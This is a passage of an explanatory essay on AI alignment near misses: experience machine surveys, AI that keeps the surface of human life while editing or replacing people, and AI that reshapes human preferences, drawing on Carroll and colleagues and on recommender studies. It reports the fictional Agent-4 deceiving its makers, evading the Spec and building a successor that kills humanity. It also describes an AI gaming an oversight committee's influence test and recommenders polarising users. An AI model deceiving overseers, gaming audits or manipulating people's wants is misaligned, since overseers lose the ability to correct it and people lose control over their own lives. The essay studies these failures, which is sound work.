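and the highest total comes from finding the best day and choosing it every time. Suppose the best day scores 10 and the second best 9.9. The AI never chooses the second. If repeating the best day cost half a point, it would switch to the second at once, so even a modest weight on novelty breaks the loop.

Boredom would lower the AI's score even if the AI gave novelty no weight of its own, because people who remembered a thousand identical days would enjoy the next one less. The AI would have to vary the days or erase people's memories each night. But an AI with every human value except novelty would presumably care about memory and truth, so it would have a reason not to erase anything. Endless repetition follows more easily from an objective that counts only how good each day feels.

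### Nozick's machine and the hedonist's reply

Unconscious people lose nearly everything that any theory of welfare counts as good. Permanent bliss is harder to condemn because the people in it feel wonderful.

Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In the passage quoted in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017), the user floats in a tank while "superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate her brain. Nozick expected people to refuse the machine, which they would have no reason to do if how life feels were all that mattered. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats this as an argument to the best explanation. Most people prefer reality, and the best explanation might be that reality is good for them, although their preference does not prove it.

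In Nozick's 1974 version of the experience machine, users come out every two years. In his 1989 version, they stay in for the rest of their lives. Trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines to anyone who wants one, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. A pleasure-maximising AI might provide something similar without asking people first.

Hedonists reply that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects her experience, a principle on which Bramble rests his case in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*. On this view, if a life in the machine and a life outside feel exactly alike, neither is better for the person who lives it. Critics answer with Shelly Kagan's example of a businessman who is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Many people think he would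 be better off if the love and respect were real, even if he felt no different.

Hedonists can also argue that something other than the value of reality explains why people refuse the machine. Experimenters have tested that claim.

### What people choose in surveys

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality over the machine. About a third of those who refused the machine seemed to reject the terms of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would not work properly. Others may have shown status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) cites research in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10 per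 cent swapped when given the chance.

Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked American undergraduates to imagine an official telling them that they already lived in a machine: "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was" (quoted in *a response to experience machine*, 2022). They could stay, with no memory of the conversation, or return to their real lives. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 50 per cent when told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 13 per cent when told they were in a maximum security prison. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual, and in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025) he still points to status quo bias and aversion to risk.

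*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports only 24 respondents for each version, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one student. The figures near one half could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Reversing the choice also doesn't remove the bias, because the machine becomes the status quo and leaving could mean losing every friend one has known. If familiarity has this much influence, people who had spent years in an AI's artificial paradise might well vote to stay, and their vote would be weak evidence that it was good for them.

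To reduce the bias, Weijers asked students about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences had happened in the machine. When asked what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on others, 54.5 per cent of 77 students chose the machine. Rowland objected that someone could value reality but still think so much extra pleasure outweighed it. He therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people online. Seventy-three chose reality for Boris and eight chose the machine.

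Rowland's respondents could not answer that the lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. Lorenzo Buscicchi writes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this flaw severely undermines the study. He defends hedonism against the machine in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (2021), where he raises what he calls the freebie problem, that even someone almost certain that only pleasure matters should choose reality if they can do so without losing any pleasure, in case reality matters too. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said in a written explanation that the choice made no difference. His result is decent evidence that people give reality some weight, but it cannot show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

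Relationships seem to account for much of the reluctance. In a later survey by Weijers, 42 per cent of 140 Americans thought it would be best for themselves to accept a permanent place in a machine with enhanced, simulated versions of the people they knew. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines, the figure was 68 per cent. An AI that plugged in all of humanity would create this second situation, since no one's family or friends would remain outside.

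These machines offer a rich simulated life, whereas electrodes would offer only pleasure. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argued that a fair test of hedonism should remove everything except pleasure. She described a world in which every sentient being receives a constant, heroin-like high with no simulated world, and asked whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents at a Chinese university said yes. Of all the surveys, this one comes closest to describing the blissful near miss. Some respondents may have imagined boredom or disgust that the machine would not allow, and a question about everyone's future invites judgements about morality as well as welfare. Still, the gap between 68 and 5.3 per cent suggests that many people would tolerate an illusion more readily than a life of nothing but pleasure.

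Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that the share of people who would accept rose from 29 to 53 per cent when they replaced the experience machine with a pill that increased pleasure but left people's perception of the world intact. An AI that gave people such a pill and let them carry on with their lives would be much harder to call a catastrophe.

### Falsehood, consent and the way back

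Most of the surveys test whether false experience is bad for people. A consistent hedonist has to say that it isn't, unless the falsehood eventually causes them pain or reduces their pleasure. The objection to false experience also doesn't apply to some kinds of bliss, since a person who feels wonderful because of an electrode, and knows why, believes nothing false.

Lack of consent is a separate objection, because an AI could force people into a real paradise as well as a false one. A hedonist can count the fear and distress people feel as the AI takes them away, but centuries of bliss would far outweigh them. Someone who accepts hedonism only as a theory of welfare can still think that people have a right to refuse, and that the AI wrongs them even while it benefits them. A hedonistic utilitarian, who judges actions only by the pleasure and pain they produce, can object to the lack of consent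 only if it reduces overall happiness.

Every hedonist should worry about being unable to leave the machine, because the AI might be wrong about what people feel. To use invented numbers, suppose ordinary life is worth 5 units of pleasure a year and real bliss is worth 10, but the machine has a 20 per cent chance of producing a miserable craving worth −20. Permanent entry then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 a year, less than the 5 from staying out. If people can try the machine briefly and leave when it fails, the expected value is close to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Whether entry is worthwhile also depends on the alternative. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy considers a terminally ill patient who could enter the machine irreversibly instead of choosing euthanasia, and suggests that unreal experience may be better than none.

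Being free to leave might not be enough, because if the AI has produced wanting without liking, people may keep choosing the stimulus even though they get no pleasure from it. They would need regular periods away from it, long enough for the craving to fade, before anyone could trust their decision to go back. The breaks in Nozick's 1974 experience machine could have served this purpose.

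## Preserving the appearance of human life without its substance

An AI could also keep people, or beings very like them, awake and busy in what looks like ordinary life. They might talk, work, marry and celebrate while none of their decisions made any difference. This could happen if an AI valued humans, but its concept of a human fitted something else better than it fitted real people.

### Why an edited human might score higher

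A trained system learns a concept such as "human" from examples in which many features occur together. For example, nearly everyone who can hold a conversation also has a body, a past and plans of their own. As in Yudkowsky's argument about smiles, the examples alone don't determine which of these features count toward being human.

The concept may then fit something outside the examples better than anything in them. Animals make similar mistakes. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher would try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. A bird can only respond to the objects it comes across, but a powerful AI could design objects to fit its concept. It could search for whatever scored highest, or for whatever took the fewest resources to make and still scored well enough.

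In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a being's score under the concept is the sum of three features, each scored out of 10. Whether the being's choices have any effect isn't counted. Upkeep is the amount of resources needed to maintain one being.

| Being | Conversation | Good temper | Approval | Score | Upkeep | Score per unit of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |
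| Edited person | 8 | 10 | 10 | 28 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Purpose-built creature | 9 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 2 | 14.5 |

An AI that had to look after existing people would edit them, raising each person's score from 17 to 28 and reducing the resources each one needs. If it could choose who exists, it would instead replace them with purpose-built creatures and get more than eight times the total score from the same resources.

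The example assumes that more of a feature always scores higher. If the concept measured resemblance to a typical person instead, ordinary people would score highest and the AI would have no reason to exaggerate features, though it might still prefer an imitation that takes fewer resources. Designers could rule out imitations by making the objective refer to particular living people, but this alone would not stop the AI from editing those people.

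### Edited, idealised and replaced humans

In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that comes out of training with one drive a little like curiosity and another a little like conservationism. It spends many resources on its strange curiosity and preserves a humanity edited to be more palatable to it. They compare this with human conservationists, who might remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonising parasites from nature if they could, or make larvae that eat living animals anaesthetise their prey first. These people sincerely want to preserve nature, but their other wishes change what they would preserve. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI that had "free people getting what they want" as one preference among millions.

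The analogy shows that an agent can want both to preserve something and to change it, but it is weaker evidence that the changes would be terrible. People want to remove parasites because parasites cause suffering, and an AI with a similar motive might remove cancer from humans, which most people would welcome. The danger depends on what the AI dislikes. If it disliked disagreement, the people it changed might be healthy and cheerful but unable to object to further changes.

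Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, expects an AI to care about an idealised human instead of existing ones. He was replying to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an AI might well care slightly about whatever weak agents already exist. Habryka argued that, by the AI's own standards, the ideal would deserve kindness more than current humans do. He suggested, very speculatively by his own account, that a language model's ideal might be a mind much better suited than any human to producing internet text. He thought few such beings would count as human by his standards, even if the AI counted them as human.

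His reason is that ideas such as kindness can come to mean very different things after long reflection and with great power, and he includes his own. He can imagine concluding that kindness gives no special place to creatures alive now, or that it favours an archetype of a rat that isn't much like a real rat. Christiano replied that this is an empirical claim about what humans would value if they thought for a long time, and he doubts that they would give up nearly all their kindness to existing creatures. Both are relying on judgement, since nobody has observed a mind reflecting for that long.

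AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has a "race" ending in which human-like creatures replace humanity. An AI called Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own interests instead of its makers'. In 2030, a later system that has inherited Agent-4's distorted values kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for future study or revival. By 2035, laboratories and datacentres cover the Earth in Agent-4's version of utopia. Bioengineered creatures, described as "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in office-like environments all day, viewing readouts of what is going on and "excitedly approving of everything", which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

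These creatures replace humanity, so they are a borderline case of a near miss, like the microscopic smileys. They also appear in just one sentence of a long piece of fiction. Kokotajlo and colleagues based this ending on what seemed most plausible to them, but they say they aren't particularly attached to the scenario.

The creatures might be well off. If they feel the excitement they show, a hedonist has to count their lives as good, and a desire theorist may have to agree, because the creatures approve of everything that happens. Someone who thinks their lives are empty needs an objective list of goods that includes something like independent judgement.

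### What overseers can record

Training depends on what developers can observe. They can read what people write, film them at work or at a wedding, and ask whether they approve. If two ways of life produce identical records, any reward based on those records will be the same for both.

Whether a choice matters is harder to record, because it depends on what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. A film of an election can show full halls, long queues and a careful count, but not whether the government would have acted differently if the other side had won. An AI trained on such material might learn to value the speeches and the queues, and find that it could keep them without letting the votes decide anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gives a reason to expect this wherever people's influence over decisions competes for resources with something the AI wants.

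Approval is especially likely to survive, because developers directly reward models for answers that people approve of. Agent-4 also has a strong drive to produce impressive research results, and creatures who are always impressed would be an ideal audience for them.

Even before anyone dies in AI 2027, humans have lost real control and kept only the appearance of it. By 2029 they realise that they are obsolete, and many pretend to do their jobs, with leaders still leading and managers still managing.

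### The forest that came to match the tables

States have rearranged the world to fit their own measurements. The best-known account of this is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott calls a society or landscape legible when an official who doesn't know it can still identify, count and manage its parts.

His opening example is scientific forestry, which developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. The crown was interested in roughly one number, the yearly revenue from a forest's timber. That number left out the leaves that fed cattle, the bark that went into medicines, and almost all the wild plants and animals. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann measured a sample plot by sending assistants through it with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They tagged every tree and subtracted the leftover nails from the number they had started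 with. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each size contained. Foresters could then estimate the yield of a whole forest from tables.

After simplifying their description of the forest, they began to simplify the forest itself. They cleared the underbrush and planted trees of the same age in straight rows, often all of one species. Real trees came to resemble the standard tree in the tables, and neatness became the sign of good management.

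The new forests were very productive for the first generation of trees, which could take 80 years to mature. The second generation grew badly, apparently because the first had lived off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Scott quotes an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Foresters put up nest boxes to replace the hollow trees where birds had lived, and raised ant colonies that schoolchildren tended. Scott calls the result a "virtual ecology", because the foresters were still planting a single species.

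An AI that altered people to match its concept of a human would be repeating the foresters' second step. But the foresters had reason to notice their mistake, because it eventually reduced their timber yield. An AI might get a similar warning if the features it valued depended on the ones it ignored. For example, if good conversation required people with real decisions to discuss, taking away their decisions would lower its score. It might then restore some freedom, or it might find an artificial substitute, like the foresters' nest boxes. The foresters also never had full control. Storms and insects spoiled their plans, and local people kept grazing animals and taking firewood. People under a much more powerful AI might have fewer ways to live outside its plan.

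Legibility has benefits too. Responding to Scott's 2010 Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above*, the economist Brad DeLong argued that states can't protect people they can't see. An AI that measured nothing about people couldn't tell who was ill or hungry, so avoiding measurement would not make it safe. The foresters did the lasting damage when they remade the forest to suit their tables.

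### Knowing what people meant and caring about it

A very capable AI would surely know that a creature bred to approve of everything isn't what people mean by a flourishing human. It could read what people have written on the subject and predict that its makers would be horrified. Hibbard and Loosemore raised similar objections to the smiley-face and dopamine-drip scenarios.

An AI can use one concept to predict people and another to decide what to aim for, so learning more about people improves its predictions without necessarily changing its aims. Many people know that a taste for sweetness helped their ancestors find nourishing food, yet they still enjoy sweeteners that provide no nourishment. Agent-4 similarly regards the Spec, the document that sets out how its makers want it to behave, as many chief executives regard piles of industry regulations. It breaks the honesty rules every day.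 Its successor's only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4, and the successor's design gives the Spec no weight. Understanding people also helps Agent-4 deceive them. When they ask about its suspicious research, it pretends the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations.

None of this makes care unlikely. An AI's knowledge might even make care easier to instil, because designers could direct the AI towards a concept it already had instead of listing every human value. Yudkowsky and Soares, in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, accept that this is possible in principle. Such an AI's goal would refer to humanity and to what humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser and knew more. They think today's training methods are far too coarse to achieve this, though they have not proved it.

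The goal would also still depend on the AI's concept of humanity. If the AI counted edited people as human, it could choose what they wanted and then faithfully give it to them. Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters more in practice that an AI let people correct it once they realise they have made a mistake, but edited people might never realise this.

### Telling substance from surface

One possible test is to measure how much difference people's choices make. For a committee that votes on an AI's projects, a simple measure of influence is

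P(project goes ahead if the committee approves) − P(project goes ahead if the committee rejects).

Suppose two committees each approve 90 per cent of proposals, in meetings that might look exactly the same. With the first, a project has a 95 per cent chance of going ahead if the committee approves it and 5 per cent if it doesn't, so the committee's influence is 0.9. With the second, the chance is 95 per cent either way, so the committee's influence is zero.

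An auditor could examine 1,000 past decisions and check what happened after the 100 rejections. But an AI that could predict the votes might propose the projects it wanted only when it expected approval, and fill the rest of the agenda with projects it didn't mind dropping. The committee would then appear to have stopped 100 projects, though it had never blocked anything the AI cared about. To prevent this, some members would have to reject proposals at random, including important ones, without the AI knowing which votes were part of the test. Influence over small matters would also be poor evidence of influence over large ones, such as whether people may change the AI. The creatures in AI 2027 never reject anything, so they could not take part in this test, and an auditor should count that as a failure.

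Another test would check whether edited people can still do what people could do before the edit, such as grieve, refuse, change their minds or leave. This would be more useful than asking the earlier people whether they approve, which would be too strict a test, since many people from 1700 would have disapproved of much of modern life. But an AI that knew in advance which abilities were on the list could preserve those and remove others, much as the foresters supplied nest boxes without bringing back the old forest.

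Both tests measure what people can do, so neither would detect the loss of consciousness that Yudkowsky describes in *Value is Fragile*. Beings who felt nothing would pass both if they could still argue, refuse and change the AI's plans.

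## Changing people so that the objective is easy to satisfy

An AI rewarded for giving people what they want can do so by changing the world, or by changing their wants to whatever is easiest to provide. The second method leads to a near miss in which people are sincerely content with lives they would once have refused. They are still the original people, altered mainly in what they want, whereas in AI 2027 other creatures replace humanity.

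### Why persuasion can pay

Suppose an AI looks after a woman called Mira, who wants to travel, argue with her friends and choose her own work. Flights are late and friends move away, so the AI earns only 0.6 out of a possible 1 in each period. Over ten periods it earns 6.0. Alternatively, it could spend two periods persuading her that she would be happier in one quiet room. She dislikes the lecturing, so those periods earn 0.2 each. After that she wants only the room, which the AI can supply perfectly, and each of the other eight periods earns 1.0. The total is

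0.2 + 0.2 + 8 × 1.0 = 8.4.

A period in the room is worth only 0.1 by Mira's original wants, so the same plan is worth 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. But an AI rewarded for how satisfied she is at each moment will choose persuasion. Over H periods, serving her present wants earns 0.6H and persuasion earns H − 1.6. The two are equal at four periods, and persuasion earns more from the fifth onwards.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this problem. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a state s′, and the system earns a reward R(s, a, s′). In the standard model, R never changes. Their version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs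 and emotions, and gives each θ its own reward function R_θ. The system's action affects the next θ as well as the next s, with probabilities

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

The model represents θ separately from the state of the world. Including θ in the state would not settle which θ to use when evaluating each step. The plan that is best by Mira's old wants is not the best by her new ones. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no plan is best by every θ that the person could come to have.

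They define an objective as creating an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy makes her wants develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. They prove a theorem for a simple case with two possible sets of wants, no randomness and a change that can't be reversed. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon, rewarding satisfaction at each moment creates an incentive to make the change. Mira's case meets this condition because 1.0 is more than 0.6. Making the persuasion more unpleasant would only delay the point at which the total gain outweighs the unpleasantness, since the unpleasantness occurs once and the gain continues.

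A shorter horizon is not a general solution. Clickbait raises engagement now but erodes users' trust in the platform, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Whose wants should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts. The table applies them to Mira, using a few more invented numbers. Once persuaded, she would rate a period of her old life at 0.3 and a period of the lecturing at 0.5. Without the AI, or with an AI that simply served her, her wants would not have changed.

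| Objective | Wants that judge the outcome | Serving | Persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has in each period | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has in each period, with no influence allowed | 6.0 | Forbidden |
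| Myopic reward | Her present wants, one period ahead | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Privileged reward | Original or new wants, as the designers choose | 6.0 or 3.0 | 1.2 or 9.0 |
| ParetoUD | Original and new wants, each compared with inaction | 6.0 and 3.0 | 1.2 and 9.0 |

Real-time and final reward both favour persuasion. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to using real-time reward. Final reward is even more permissive, because Mira's earlier objections no longer count once she has changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues say that the usual training of chatbots on user approval is close to final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it.

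Initial reward protects Mira here, but it would have trapped her if she had already been in the room when the AI arrived. The AI would then have kept her there and persuaded her to stay if she grew restless. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging them. Retraining the chatbot later may not help, because by then the user may ask for more of the same.

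Initial reward can also give an AI a reason to change people. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him working as one, however miserable he is. Natural shifts reward has the same flaw if Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI. It also gives the AI no reason to help people develop better desires than they would have developed alone.

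Constrained real-time reward rules out all influence, which leaves the system nothing to do in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Under myopic reward, the AI doesn't try to persuade Mira, but only because the lecturing is unpleasant. If her first period of persuasion had earned 0.7, the AI would have chosen it. Privileged reward works if the designers choose the right wants, such as those people would have if they knew more, but the formal model doesn't determine which wants are right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems sinister and influence that seems welcome, such as piano lessons that a child might hate at first and later be glad of.

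ParetoUD is their own proposal. It begins with policies that are "unambiguously desirable", which means that every reachable set of wants rates them at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, judged by θ throughout. From these it selects a policy that nobody could improve by one set of wants without making it worse by another. The main drawback, in Carroll and colleagues' view, is that inaction may be the only policy that qualifies.

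Mira's case shows that ParetoUD can also be too permissive. Suppose inaction scores zero by both sets of wants, perhaps because she depends on the AI for everything. Persuasion then qualifies, since its scores of 1.2 and 9.0 are both above zero. If she would have walked out of the room had the AI not persuaded her, no other plan scores as well by her new wants, so the selection step doesn't rule persuasion out either. But if she could manage well enough alone that inaction scored 2.0 by both sets of wants, persuasion would no longer qualify, while serving her still would. The rule therefore gives people less protection the more they depend on the AI.

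### What simulated recommenders learned

Early evidence about this incentive came from simulated recommender systems, which choose what people see on a news site or social network. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a simulated recommender that had to predict which articles users would click. It could do better by improving its predictions or by making the users more predictable. The simulation assumed that putting an article at the top always increased users' interest in its topic, and that users who liked the top article became more likely to return.

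Each learner's stated objective was only to predict the next click. In half the runs, the researchers added population-based training, which regularly replaced the worst fifth of 20 learners with copies of the best fifth. Accuracy then rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Selecting learners by results had rewarded them for effects they weren't meant to pursue, so a designer can't assume that a system is short-sighted just because its stated objective is. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between groups of users, so that no learner could benefit from having changed its users. This worked in two very simple tests but not in the recommender.

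Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2024 paper on changing reward functions, had warned in 2019 that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning might alter their users' interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested this idea by simulating political article recommendations. Their system made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking each of the other two kinds. The simulation was designed so that articles from the opposing side made users more attached to their own side, an effect loosely based on social media research.

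The system learned to exploit this. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. During the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which made them more left-wing. It then gave them left-wing articles for the rest of the session. Right-wing users got the reverse, while centrists, whom the system could not polarise, mostly got centrist articles. A much simpler strategy earned about as many clicks by recommending articles at random for the first third of the session and then keeping to whichever source had done best. Even so, the system still learned to polarise people each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

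Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to remove the incentive. They represented preferences as directions on a circle and started all users near 130 degrees. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The researchers compared a recommender that looked one step ahead with two that planned further. They also rewarded one of those two for choices that users would have valued under their initial preferences and under their "natural" preferences, which are the ones they would have developed if recommendations were random. The table gives the average total value over ten steps.

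| Preferences used to judge | One step ahead | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term system achieved the most engagement, but its choices had a slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent and greatly improved the other two scores. The second system was trained to improve exactly those scores, so the improvement shows that the method worked as designed, not that the users were better off. Carroll and colleagues say they set up the simulation so that a long-term system would act on the incentive. In all three studies, the researchers built the users' susceptibility into the simulation, so the results show that learning systems can find shifts in preferences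 that increase their reward, but not how often such shifts are possible on real platforms.

### Experiments with real users

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent experiment on real users, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned American users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current political news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not detectably change.

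Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. If an AI changed what people want in a similar way, removing the AI might not restore what they wanted before.

These results show that a feed can change attitudes, but not that X's algorithm promoted conservative content because conservative users are easier to engage. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes closer to the mechanism in the simulations. It reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour during the campaign, and the platform stayed more engaging after the campaign ended. But people can use a platform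 more without wanting anything new, so the result is only indirect evidence of a preference shift.

Trust may make such shifts easier. In the laboratory study *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people rated songs after music recommenders of varying accuracy signalled a like or dislike. The signals affected how much people said they liked the songs, and dislike signals had a stronger effect when people trusted the recommender. People trusted accurate recommenders more, so a system could gain influence over their tastes by first serving them well. None of these three experiments tested whether a system learned to change people because doing so raised its reward.

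### Sour grapes and education

Mira's contentment resembles what philosophers call an adaptive preference, a want that has shrunk to fit what a person can get. Jon Elster gave the classic account in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objected to how such wants arise. Frustration changes what the fox wants without his choosing or noticing it, whereas someone who trains herself to want less is deliberately shaping her own character.

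Elster also argued that if a person is free to do what she wants and free not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped that desire. This test would rule out an AI that locked Mira in the room until she came to like it, but not one that talked her into staying with the door open, so it offers little protection against a very persuasive system.

Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction is a poor measure of how people are doing, since those who live with lasting deprivation often learn to be content with very little. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. Sen proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

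Martha Nussbaum developed this into a list of central capabilities. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them that they were entitled to better. The programme made them harder to satisfy by changing what they wanted, so an AI rewarded for their satisfaction would have had a reason to leave them as they were.

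One sign of an illegitimate change is that it makes people easier to please, to the benefit of whoever caused it, but this sign is not conclusive. Recovering from an addiction can also make a person easier to satisfy, and advertising often makes people harder to satisfy. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many adapted wants are reasonable if the person endorses them on reflection. A runner who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess is not like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

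Another approach is to ask whether the system would have acted differently if it couldn't change what people want. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this approach to define the exploitation of user tampering, comparing the recommender's policy with the one it would have learned if recommendations didn't affect preferences. Their definition covers influence that serves the system's reward, but a good teacher would fail the same test, because she chooses lessons for their effect on the pupil. Unlike a manipulative recommender, she gives reasons the pupil can check, lets him disagree, and would teach the same thing even if it made him harder to satisfy.

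Education also exposes people to alternatives. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who discovers her tastes through what a provider offers her. She learns what she likes if the offers vary enough, but if they vary only in closely related ways, she learns little from further experience, which may even reinforce a mistake. An AI could let Mira try a hundred rooms without helping her discover whether she would prefer to leave.

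Even with good records of what people wanted, it may be hard to tell which changes to respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what an AI should do when people's moral judgements change over time. The AI could give more weight to later answers if they reflect better-formed views, or use methods that tolerate noise if the answers vary at random. To choose between these, it would need to know why the answers changed, which a manipulative system would have most reason to conceal.

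### How the remedies can fail

If an AI judges everything by what people wanted at the start, it may keep giving them those things for the rest of their lives. Mira would still be travelling at 80, even if she no longer wanted to. Updating the record of her wants every few years would let them change as she aged, but an AI that planned beyond the next update could exploit this by persuading her to want things that are easier to provide. It would earn no reward for the persuasion before the update, but afterwards it would be rewarded for satisfying her new wants.

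A penalty for changing people's wants has to grow as the AI's gains from the change accumulate. Suppose designers deducted a one-time 5 points from the AI's score for changing Mira's wants. Over ten periods, persuasion would then score 3.4 instead of 8.4, compared with 6.0 for serving her. Over 17 or more periods, however, persuasion would still score higher. Deducting 0.4 for every period in which her wants remained changed would remove the incentive permanently, but only if the designers could detect the change.

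What triggers the penalty also matters. If the AI loses reward whenever Mira's wants depart from their starting point, it has a reason to keep her away from books, new friends and anything else that might change her mind. Krueger and colleagues avoid this by distinguishing between removing a system's incentive to change preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. Designers could penalise only changes that would not have happened without the AI, but they would have to know what Mira would otherwise have wanted. A random recommender can stand in for "nature" in a simulation, but for people who have grown up under a powerful AI, there may be no meaningful estimate of who they would have been without it.

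*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes two caps on influence, one for any single step and one for the total over a set time. Both apply to the shift from a baseline that depends on a person's culture and stage of life. The total cap prevents a system from moving someone a long way by tiny steps, unless the baseline moves too. If 0 is Mira's old life, 1 is the room, and the baseline resets every year, a cap of 0.05 a year would let a system move her all the way to the room in 20 years. A fixed baseline would prevent this but bring back the problem of freezing her. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, the paper suggests comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation. An AI could game this comparison, like the test of edited people's abilities, by preserving only what the auditors check.

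People often welcome influence, such as help to exercise more or to enjoy difficult music. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) therefore argues that systems should learn people's meta-preferences, meaning what they want to want. A designer might go further and require that a person endorse a change both before and after it happens. Asking beforehand blocks changes the person would have rejected, and asking again afterwards catches those they come to regret.

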